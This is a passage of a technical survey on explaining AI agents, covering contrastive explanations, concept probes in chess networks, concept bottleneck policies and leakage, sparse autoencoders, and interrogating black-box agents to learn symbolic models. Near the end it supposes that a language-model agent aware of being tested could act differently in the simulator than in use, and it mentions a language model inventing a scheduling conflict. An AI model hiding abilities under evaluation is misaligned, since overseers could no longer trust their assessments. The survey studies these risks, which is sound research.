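More samples don't help when two concepts always occur together. Suppose the delivery robot can climb the ramp only with a well-charged battery, but the observer believes it can't climb in the dark. If the robot charges in the morning and its battery runs down by evening, every successful climb happens in daylight. Ordinary runs then never rule out "it is daylight" as a requirement for climbing, and the explanation confirms the observer's mistake. Even if "battery charged" is also on the list, the formula favors whichever concept is rarer. To separate the two, the program would have to simulate a charged robot at night, but the search samples only states near the plan and the foil, so it may never reach that case.

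Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, discuss the same risk for systems that interpret what people want. A system may settle on a hypothesis that uses its existing concepts when it needs a new concept, so they recommend that it always remain somewhat uncertain. They add that the human vocabulary may be too small for an AI system more capable than people. The system would then have to teach the person a concept before giving an explanation.

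### Language models as interpreters

The method in *Bridging the Gap* requires the user to state the foil as a complete alternative plan, which people seldom do. In an experiment in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), 200 people read short stories that led to questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?". One group chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind, for example that Sally might have turned on the air conditioning. Their choices correlated most strongly with another group's judgements of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82), and less with what a third group had expected to happen next (r = 0.58). So what an observer expected beforehand is an imperfect guide to the foil in their question. Language models were inconsistent at this task. GPT-5.2 picked people's most common choice in 10 of 15 stories, and the older Llama 3.1 did so in 12. Newer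 models may do better, but asking the user "instead of what?" is an easy safeguard.

Once the foil is known, a language model can translate it into something a simulator can run. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a learned policy that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One language model selects the kind of explanation a question needs. If the user asks why the agent doesn't use a simple on-off controller, a second model writes the code for one, a third checks it, and a fourth helps to repair errors. The simulator runs the controller, and a fifth model describes the outcome. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, the system chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions.

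The system also accepts vague foils such as "more conservative" behaviour. It converts the phrase into a number α and, at each step, moves the pump setting only that fraction of the way towards the agent's choice. If the agent raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts and α is 0.3, the conservative version goes to 2.6 volts at the first step and 3.02 at the second. The comparison depends on this translation, and the user may have meant something else by "conservative". Kim and colleagues judged the resulting explanations themselves, without a user study.

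Other researchers use language models to put a solver's answer into words. Planning researchers commonly turn a foil into constraints, find a plan that obeys them and compare it with the original, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, add the foil to a timetabling problem and require the result to be as good as the best solution. If no timetable satisfies all the constraints, a solver finds a minimal set that conflict, and a language model turns that set into prose.

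One of their examples shows why the solver matters. A student asks why a programming course isn't in the third semester. Moving it there would have been just as good, so the solver finds no conflict. A language model given only the timetable and the course data accepted the question's premise and invented a clash with prerequisites. People may not catch such inventions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had language models describe an agent's behaviour from a decision tree that imitates it, without a foil from the user. They found that lay people struggle to spot made-up facts.

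Explanations that users find more helpful don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with a planner that could explain conflicts between goals. Half asked questions in their own words through a language model, and half used fixed questions and answer templates. The language-model group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but scored about the same (20.8 against 20.5, out of a possible 27). The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but the study did not measure whether the answers it wrote were correct.

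Language models can also supply the concepts. In *GRAIL* (2026), a language model provides general descriptions of concepts, and the agent learns from experience what they mean in its environment. These concepts are part of the agent's own policy. For explanations, Kambhampati and colleagues want the system to use a concept with the same meaning as the user, which a language model's general description can't guarantee.

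A language model could propose new concepts whenever the search in *Bridging the Gap* runs out of them, and the search would still test each one against the simulator. But the longer the list, the more likely it is that an irrelevant concept passes by chance. If the model added 200 irrelevant concepts that each hold in 99% of states and vary independently, about one of them would be expected to hold in all of 500 successful samples.

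## Human concepts inside a trained network

The search in *Bridging the Gap* tests the user's concepts against a simulator, so its answers describe the task and would be the same for any policy. A concept-based explanation of a deep reinforcement learning agent instead connects the agent's actions to a human concept, such as "the ramp is wet", inside the policy network. Such an explanation can make three separate claims about the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input:

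- The concept is readable: a simple program can tell from the activations whether the concept holds.
- The policy uses the concept: altering the part of the activations that carries it changes the probabilities of the actions.
- The concept is steerable: the actions change in the way the concept's meaning predicts. A robot whose activations now indicate a wet ramp becomes less likely to climb it.

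### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled states. The weights also define a direction in activation space, the concept activation vector, which points from states without the concept towards states with it.

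Suppose one layer of the delivery robot's network has only two activations, z₁ and z₂:

| State | z₁ | z₂ | Probe score, z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet ramp | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| wet ramp | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| dry ramp | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| dry ramp | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Neither activation alone separates wet from dry, but a probe with weights 1 and −1 classifies every case correctly. To test whether the policy uses the concept, a researcher can push the activations towards "wet" by adding 1 to z₁ and subtracting 1 from z₂. The effect depends on how the later layers calculate the robot's preference for the ramp over the corridor.

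| Preference for the ramp | Change after the push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ − 3 | 0 | readable, but not used |
| z₁ − z₂ | +2 | used, but a wet ramp attracts the robot |
| z₂ − z₁ | −2 | used, and steerable as expected |

The probe is equally accurate for all three networks, so its success shows only that the concept can be read from them. Unlike the probe, the push can show whether a robot's choice depends on the concept. If the locked-door robot kept climbing after a push towards "wet", the ramp's safety would not be its reason for climbing.

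### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network for human chess concepts at every layer and at many points in training.

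They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written rules for judging positions, and they wrote another 116 themselves. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new ones. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on few of a layer's 16,384 activations, so that the probe couldn't easily compute the concept itself. For comparison, they also trained probes that took the raw board as input, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

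For concepts with a continuous value, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Stockfish's overall judgement of a position was barely readable early in training. By step 64,000 of a million, the score exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more readable from layer to layer, so the network does some looking ahead without the tree search. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at any point.

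In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange because Stockfish's search plays it out, whereas AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate the position as it stands.

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They explain that causation is hard to test because changing one concept on the board can change another. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety puts the king in check if the queen was shielding it. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never arises in play.

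They found that some concepts, such as threats, were most readable in early layers and became less so in later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in a different kind of chess network, trained to predict good moves without self-play or search. Probe accuracy for six strategic concepts fell from as much as 85% in early layers to 50–65% in late ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the network's later representations become "alien".

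A probe can't establish that conclusion. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a concept may become harder to detect because the network has already used it, or because later layers encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't read. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10–20% on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, their results show falls of about 1 to 12 percentage points.

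### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen line and a worse one.
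3. They kept a vector only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero. This student trained on positions that exemplify the concept, and they tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

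As printed, a vector of zeros satisfies the condition in the second step, so a working version has to require a positive margin.

Schut and colleagues tested whether concept vectors affect play by pushing AlphaZero's activations towards the vectors for familiar strategic themes. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes, and the vectors that had best separated test positions helped most. This is good evidence that the vectors for familiar themes can steer the network. The main evidence for the new concepts is that others could learn them.

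The human learners were four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
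|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which makes 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Schut and colleagues found that concept positions helped the student network much more than random positions did, but their study of the grandmasters had no control group. The players may have learned what AlphaZero's moves are like in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

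### Concepts from experts' rules

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) requires a concept in a sequential task to be part of human knowledge of the task, relevant to the goal, and applicable in many situations. In chess, "king safety" meets all three conditions. "Higher Q-value" fails because it isn't knowledge about chess, and "knight on A4" fails because by itself it has no connection with winning.

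One system learns to match a move with a sentence such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". Experts' rules determine which concepts apply to which moves in the training examples. During training, the agent gets an extra reward when a move matches a concept. After training, the same system explains the agent's moves to people.

In Connect 4, the system picked the wrong explanation about 14% of the time, but the agent still reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without the extra rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent learned about as fast as one with a reward function written by experts. This is unsurprising, because the concepts for that game came from the same reward function.

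In a study with 75 people, those who read concept explanations of an expert agent's Connect 4 moves improved significantly more than those who saw only the moves, the moves' estimated values, or nothing. In Lunar Lander, with 105 people, the explanations helped significantly only after the researchers filtered out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps. However, players were scored with the expert-defined reward functions used to train the agents, and in Connect 4 these reward the concepts named in the explanations, so someone told to play in the centre would score higher for doing so whether or not they won more games.

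The system never examines the policy's activations, so its explanations don't show that any concept is readable, used or steerable in the agent's network. They describe what is good about a move according to the experts' rules. They can help someone learn the game, but the policy may have chosen the move for another reason.

### Policies that decide through named concepts

Researchers can also build the policy so that it must base every decision on named concepts. In a concept bottleneck policy, one part turns the input into concept values, and another part chooses the action from those values alone. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such policies for nine Atari games. A program lists the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small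 network learns to choose actions from these values, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

The tree for Pong showed that the agent returned the ball by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agent did no better than random play. Ordinary deep networks failed in the same way, although their saliency maps had marked the ball and both paddles as important.

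Hiding the paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, so the collapse is weaker evidence that the deep networks used the shortcut than the tree is for the concept agent. The concept bottleneck let the researchers see and remove the shortcut, though it didn't prevent it. A new agent without the opponent in its list of objects could play both versions of the game.

The concept agents did at least as well as the deep networks on all nine games and slightly better on five. However, they received a nearly perfect list of objects taken from the game's memory. The researchers also removed concepts they considered irrelevant and added rewards in some games. In Skiing, concept agents without this guidance did worse than random play. Delfosse and colleagues add that performance drops when a learned object extractor replaces the game's memory as the source of objects at test time, and that a list of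 objects can't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

Concept labels also take work to collect. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work by alternating between learning concepts and learning the policy, and by requesting labels only for the most informative states. It needed at most 500 labels in three environments and 5,000 in two harder ones, with no loss of performance. So labeling can take little work when someone knows the right concepts, but a policy can't make up for a concept that is missing from the list.

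### Information that leaks past the concepts

If the concept layer is a trained network, its values can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose the ramp is always wet, and the delivery robot's concept network gives "the ramp is wet" a probability of 0.91 when the lobby lights are on and 0.92 when they are off. The part that chooses the action can learn to take the ramp only when the value is 0.91. A person would read "wet" in both cases and not learn that the route depends on the lights.

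*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is entropy, y is the output, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is its probability. If the lights are on half the time, knowing that the ramp is wet leaves one bit of uncertainty about the route. The exact probability removes that uncertainty, so one bit leaks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, to distinguish it from information about other concepts.

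Most research on leakage concerns image classification. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a case where uninformative concepts still give high accuracy. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage also makes it harder to intervene on concepts. If someone corrects "wet" from 0.92 to 0, they also erase the signal about the lights, and the robot may react in a way unrelated to water. Rounding every concept to yes or no removes the extra decimals, but leakage may persist, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021).

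The Atari agents avoid this kind of leakage because fixed formulas calculate their relations. The Pong shortcut is a different problem, because the value named "opponent's height" was the opponent's height, but in this game it also revealed where the ball was.

### Finding concepts without a list

Probes and concept bottlenecks need a list of concepts in advance, but a sparse autoencoder starts from a layer's activations. A layer usually represents more quantities than it has activations, so each activation mixes several of them. The autoencoder converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input, and learns to reconstruct the activations from these features. Ideally, each feature tracks one quantity, which a person can then name.

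*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies closely related methods to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistent the cases were in which each feature was active. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while single neurons averaged 2.05. Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule for each selected feature and checked it against the feature's activity, using precision (the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule) and recall (the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active).

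| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The queen feature is inactive in nine out of ten cases where the threat exists, so the network may still represent a threat when the feature is inactive. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature names that describe more cases than the features detect.

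They also tested how the features affect the network's choice of move. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. By switching features off and measuring how the probabilities changed, they traced this preference to features that give too much weight to defence involving a white pawn. This goes beyond what McGrath and colleagues could show with probes, and is similar to the evidence from the Sokoban agent, whose plan researchers could rewrite. However, the detailed analysis covers only one position.

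Other recent work shows that concepts can be read from a network more than that the network uses them. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules and compares their features with concept labels. The features are also trained to predict the agent's action, which favours information relevant to behaviour but doesn't prove that the agent uses it. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a feature of a robot's policy might be named "the gripper closing on the black bowl", which means only that the feature is active when the gripper is closing on the bowl.

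Language models can supply the concept names or labels. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a common approach in image classification, in which a language model lists the concepts most relevant to a task and a second model, trained on images and text, labels the images. For reinforcement learning, the language model in *GRAIL* writes functions that describe concepts such as "left", and these functions guide the agent's learning. Using language models saves human work, but they can only propose concepts that people already have words for.

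### Concepts that have no name

The most useful concepts in a strong policy may have no human name. *State2Explanation* would exclude such concepts, because its conditions require a concept to belong to human knowledge. Schut and colleagues used puzzles to convey the new concepts instead of naming them. One grandmaster described part of an AlphaZero plan, a pawn advance near its own exposed king, as "not natural".

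The teaching result also counts against the objection, since people learned from the puzzles without having names for the concepts. Once the grandmasters saw the solutions, they could often explain them in ordinary chess terms. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack later. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often applies familiar concepts but gives less weight to material and more to space. If so, many of its "new" concepts could be described by combining existing words in new ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites similar evidence from Go, where human players improved after superhuman programs appeared.

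The study can't show that most of AlphaZero's useful concepts are teachable, because the researchers had discarded every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn. Some of the discarded vectors were probably noise or familiar concepts, and others may have been useful but too hard to teach. The grandmaster who studied one of the remaining concepts, which involved gaining space while behind in material, seems not to have learned it, finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missing it in one afterwards.

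The learners were also among the best players in the world and had time to study. Someone passing the delivery robot would see a few examples at most and might draw the wrong lesson. If every example of a feature showed a wet ramp on a dark day, they could conclude that the robot avoids the dark. As with predictability, researchers could check for such mistakes by asking people what the agent will do, but in situations those people haven't seen before.

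## Questioning a black-box agent to build a symbolic model of it

Probes and autoencoders need access to a network's activations, which a robot's users may not have. Users can still give the robot instructions and see what happens. Several research groups have written programs that do this systematically, having the agent carry out short plans and building a symbolic model from the results. The model describes when each of the agent's actions works and what it changes, whereas the search in *Bridging the Gap* explains one foil at a time. It does not predict which action the agent will choose. The next section examines stand-in models that do, such as decision trees that imitate a policy.

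### Plans as questions

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) introduces the agent interrogation algorithm. The algorithm needs a list of the agent's actions, a simulator, and the user's vocabulary of facts, each with a rule for checking it in the simulator.

A question consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent runs the plan in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. For example, the starting state might have a truck and a package at the depot, and the plan might be to load the package, drive to the shop and unload it. If the answer is "one step, package in truck, truck at depot", the truck couldn't drive.

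There are too many possible models to test one by one. For every fact and action, a model specifies whether the action needs the fact to be true, needs it to be false, or doesn't depend on it, and whether the action makes the fact true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because an action that needs a fact to be true can't change it by making it true, and the same goes for false. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of a fact and an action. Two actions and five facts form ten pairs, so they allow 7¹⁰ models, about 280 million.

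### Comparing partial models

The algorithm starts with an empty model and fills one slot at a time. A slot is one fact in the preconditions or effects of one action, and its value can be true, false or absent. The algorithm takes two candidate values, finds a question on which their predictions differ, asks the agent, and discards the candidate whose prediction was wrong. This also rules out every fuller model built from that candidate, which would be three models after one more slot, nine after two, and so on.

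An ordinary planner generates the question. The algorithm gives the planner an artificial task with two copies of the world, one for each candidate model. An action is available if at least one model allows it. The goal is to reach a point where the copies differ, or where only one model allows the next action. Any plan that reaches this goal distinguishes the two models. Since they differ in a single slot, the plan always ends with the action that contains that slot.

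In one example, a delivery agent has this action, which the algorithm doesn't know:

```
load (package, truck, place)
  preconditions:  truck at place, package at place
  adds:           package in truck
  deletes:        package at place
```

Suppose the algorithm has found the first precondition and is now testing whether loading puts the package in the truck. It hasn't considered the package's location yet.

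1. The planner proposes a question: the truck is at the depot, and the agent loads the package. One candidate predicts that the package will be in the truck, and the other predicts no change.
2. The agent can't load, because the package isn't at the depot. A failed plan doesn't show which candidate is right, so the algorithm keeps both.
3. It searches its stored states for one that shares these facts and in which loading works. It finds one where the package is at the depot too. By varying the extra facts one at a time, it identifies the package's location as a precondition.
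4. From this state, loading works and puts the package in the truck, so the algorithm discards the candidate with no effect.
5. The package is also no longer at the depot, so the algorithm discards the candidate in which loading leaves that fact alone.

As printed, the rule for the third step would label the package's location irrelevant, because loading works once that fact is added. A working version has to label such a fact required.

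Verma and colleagues also describe asking the agent to load the same package twice. The agent completes only the first load, because that load removes the package from the depot. They offer this question as a way to distinguish two candidate models that differ on whether a package must be at the depot to be loaded. But neither model deletes the package's old location after a load, so both predict that the second load will work, and the question can't distinguish them.

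### What the theorem guarantees

Verma and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's. It may return several models if no question distinguishes them. The proof assumes that a symbolic model written using the user's facts can describe the agent's actions exactly, and that the algorithm has suitable starting states. In the experiments, it collected up to 60 starting states from random walks, so an action that worked in none of them would be hard to learn about.

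The researchers tested the algorithm on ten standard planning domains, with the true model hidden. In the table, a fact pattern is a fact with blanks, such as "package at place".

| Domain | Fact patterns | Actions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 535 |

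The algorithm needed 535 questions to recover the correct model for Freecell, which allows up to 7¹⁰⁰⁰ models. At 2.24 seconds each, the questions took about 20 minutes. The algorithm also recovered the correct model for two simulated agents that reported states as images, using 201 questions for one and 252 for the other, after the researchers had written a classifier for each fact.

They compared it with FAMA, which learns from recorded runs and asks no questions. FAMA sometimes got close to the true model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more runs came in. When the runs didn't show everything the actions could do, it added false preconditions.

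### Re-assessing an agent after an update

An agent may change after someone has modelled it. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery and, after an update, needs a full one. Mission planners who don't know about the change would fail to collect enough samples. Their method, DAAISy, starts from the old model and questions the agent only about the parts that may have changed.

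Gained abilities are easy to notice because the agent does something impossible under the old model. A lost ability leaves no such evidence because the agent stops using it, so DAAISy requires the agent to plan optimally. If the old model allows a shorter plan than the one the agent followed, the agent must have lost an ability. The program finds the first point where the two plans differ and marks everything about the shorter plan's action there as unknown.

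To find out whether a fact is a precondition of an action, the program can take a state in which the action worked, remove that fact and ask the agent to try again. In the earlier example of a robot whose battery was charged only in daylight, this would add the missing test of a charged robot at night.

The researchers tested DAAISy on six planning domains, giving it ten observed steps in each. They created the old models by changing the true ones at random. The table shows how many questions each method needed to reach the same accuracy when half of the model had changed.

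| Domain | Full interrogation | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 40.0 | 11.4 |
| Rovers | 316.0 | 61.0 |

The full interrogation recovers the whole model, but DAAISy may not. It questions a part of the old model only when an observed run conflicts with it, so it can miss many changes if it observes only ten steps. When everything had changed, Nayyar and colleagues could report only that the accuracy of DAAISy's model was at least 50% in every domain.

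### Discovering high-level capabilities

A list of preconditions for each keystroke wouldn't tell a user much about a game-playing agent. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) distinguishes an agent's actions, the choices available to it, from its capabilities, the things it can bring about by taking those actions. In the paper's example game, the hero, Link, has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. "Defeat the monster" is a capability that may take many keystrokes.

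The method has two phases. In the first, the agent solves random tasks, and the program translates each state the agent passes through into the user's facts. Many consecutive states look the same in these terms, so the program keeps only the changes. It treats each change as a candidate capability and replaces particular objects with variables to merge similar candidates.

In the second phase, the program completes the descriptions by asking whether the agent can get from one state to another. The agent tries to do so using its own planner or policy. One finished capability description is roughly that a player next to a living monster can reach a state where the monster is dead and its square is empty.

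The method's guarantees hold if the game is deterministic, the agent sees the whole game state, and the user's facts can express the capabilities. The agent must also be able to move between any two detailed states that look the same to the user. In the game, the user's facts don't include which way Link is facing, so Link must be able to turn round. Under these conditions, the agent can do whatever the model describes, and with enough random runs, the program finds every capability that the user's facts can express.

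In a user study with 108 recruits, one group read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. After screening, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. Participants saw pairs of game screens and chose a sequence that would lead from the first screen to the second. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and got more of them right, though the researchers report no significance test for accuracy.

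Part of the speed gain probably comes from shorter answers, since one keystroke option listed 13 key presses. The questions also asked how Link could reach a given state rather than what the agent would do, although the researchers' hypothesis was partly about prediction.

### Actions with random outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, by Verma, Karia and Srivastava, introduces QACE, a method that extends the questions to agents whose actions can have several outcomes. The paper's example is a café robot that can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. The robot picks up the item in 70% of attempts, the battery runs out in 20%, and nothing happens in 10%.

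QACE has the agent follow a small policy rather than a fixed plan, because the right second step depends on how the first one turned out. An example is "if you are holding an item, go to the dishwasher; if you are there, put it in". The agent runs the policy several times (five in the experiments). QACE first learns which outcomes are possible, using much the same elimination as before, and then estimates each one's probability as the share of runs in which it occurred.

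Verma, Karia and Srivastava proved that the result converges to the true model under three conditions:

- The user's vocabulary is exactly the set of facts that the true model uses. If it contains extra facts, the theorem still guarantees that the model includes nothing false, but not that it is complete.
- For each action, there is at least one state from which all its outcomes look different. If the delivery robot sometimes slips and sometimes slips and drops its parcel, the program has to test it with a parcel.
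- The number of attempts grows without limit.

After 100 attempts, the standard error of a 70% estimate is still about 5 percentage points.

QACE was accurate on all five simulated agents that the researchers tested. They compared it on four of these with GLIB, which learns by setting the agent distant goals. QACE was faster on three, matching the final accuracy of GLIB's stronger version with at most 4% as many samples. GLIB was slightly better on the fourth, a warehouse robot with only two capabilities.

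The researchers suggest using such models in explanation methods that need a model of the agent. For example, QACE could make the delivery robot climb the ramp 100 times. If it never slipped, the observer could be 95% confident that the chance of a slip is below 3%, which corrects their belief that it slips half the time. Model reconciliation needs this kind of correction, which here would come from tests on the robot rather than from a hand-written model.

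### When the user's facts cannot describe the agent

All these guarantees require the user's facts to be adequate. A missing fact can show up as a contradiction, when the same described state leads to success once and failure another time. But the model can also be wrong without a contradiction. Suppose the delivery robot can climb the ramp if the ramp is dry or if the robot has grip tyres. The symbolic models in these papers can't express "or". If the program starts from a dry ramp and a robot with grip tyres, and removes one fact at a time, the robot still climbs. The program concludes that neither fact matters, so the model wrongly predicts that the robot can climb a wet ramp on ordinary tyres.

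*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictions to extend the vocabulary. It starts with a robot that has trained skills, such as stacking, but no facts. A language model that can interpret images suggests sequences of skills to try, and the program favours those that mix predicted successes with predicted failures and include pairs of skills it has rarely tried together.

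The program looks for two attempts at the same skill, one successful and one failed, that the current symbolic model doesn't distinguish. It shows the pair to the language model and asks for a fact that distinguishes them. It keeps the new fact only if the fact improves how well the symbolic model accounts for all the attempts so far.

The researchers tested the learned models by using them to plan in a simulated kitchen. Easy problems took up to 7 steps and hard ones up to 15. The last column shows how often each model correctly found no plan for an impossible goal.

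| Source of the facts | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible goals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| The simulator's own facts | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Language model without the contradiction test | 23% | 2% | 63% |

The last row shows how much the contradiction test contributes. On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper recognised only two thirds of the impossible goals, so its models sometimes included abilities the robot didn't have. Yang and colleagues proved that, once the program resolves every contradiction, the model's account of where skills succeed matches every recorded attempt. Their proof that the learned model approaches the true one also assumes that the language model labels every fact correctly. The facts have readable names, but the researchers judged them by how well the robot planned, not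 by whether people interpreted the names as the language model did.

### Models from recorded runs

Agents built on language models may have too many possible actions to list. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of such an agent from recordings of its runs, without questioning it. A language model groups the agent's commands and the responses to them into categories, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step of every run. The program then arranges the labelled runs as a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. This produces a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each arrow between them.

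Such a diagram can show loops in which the agent gets stuck, or decisions that usually lead to success. It can also be large, so the researchers cut it down for explanation. Keeping only paths that lead to success reduced one diagram from 57 states to 7. Another method merged groups of states that the agent moves back and forth between, but this hid a step that mattered for success.

With 20 runs per task, the probability estimates are rough. If the agent takes a branch in 6 of the 20 runs, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the diagrams.

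LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, recover a program for each wrong answer that a person or a language model gave to a visual puzzle. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, begins with a program for the correct rule. Given the wrong answer, a language model proposes small edits to this program that might have produced it. The method runs each edited program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer exactly.

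For example, one rule was to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That program works for the first two example pairs but fails on the third.

The method found matching programs for about half of people's wrong answers and for 52% to 63% of those from the four language-model setups tested. Running each program rules out explanations that sound plausible but don't reproduce the answer. However, the typical human error had two different matching programs, and one answer isn't enough to tell which is right. LeGris and colleagues add that a matching program does not by itself describe how the solver arrived at the rule.

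### Faithful simulators and honest answers

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulator carry over into the recovered model. If the simulated ramp has too much friction, for example, the model will correctly show that the simulated robot never slips, even though a real one might.

A single wrong answer can also make the agent interrogation algorithm permanently discard the correct candidate. If each answer in the Freecell test had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer among the 535 would be 41%. SkillWrapper tolerates some errors because it scores each new fact on all its attempts.

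Questioning an agent this way also assumes that it behaves the same in the test as it would elsewhere. A planner that runs whatever plan it receives cannot do otherwise, but a language-model agent might. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a recent model often considered that it might be undergoing a test. Such an agent could decline to do something in the simulator but do it in use, and the recovered model would then lack that ability.

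Verma and colleagues also suggest asking an agent that can look ahead to predict a plan's outcome without running it. The resulting model would describe the agent's view of itself, including any mistakes in that view.

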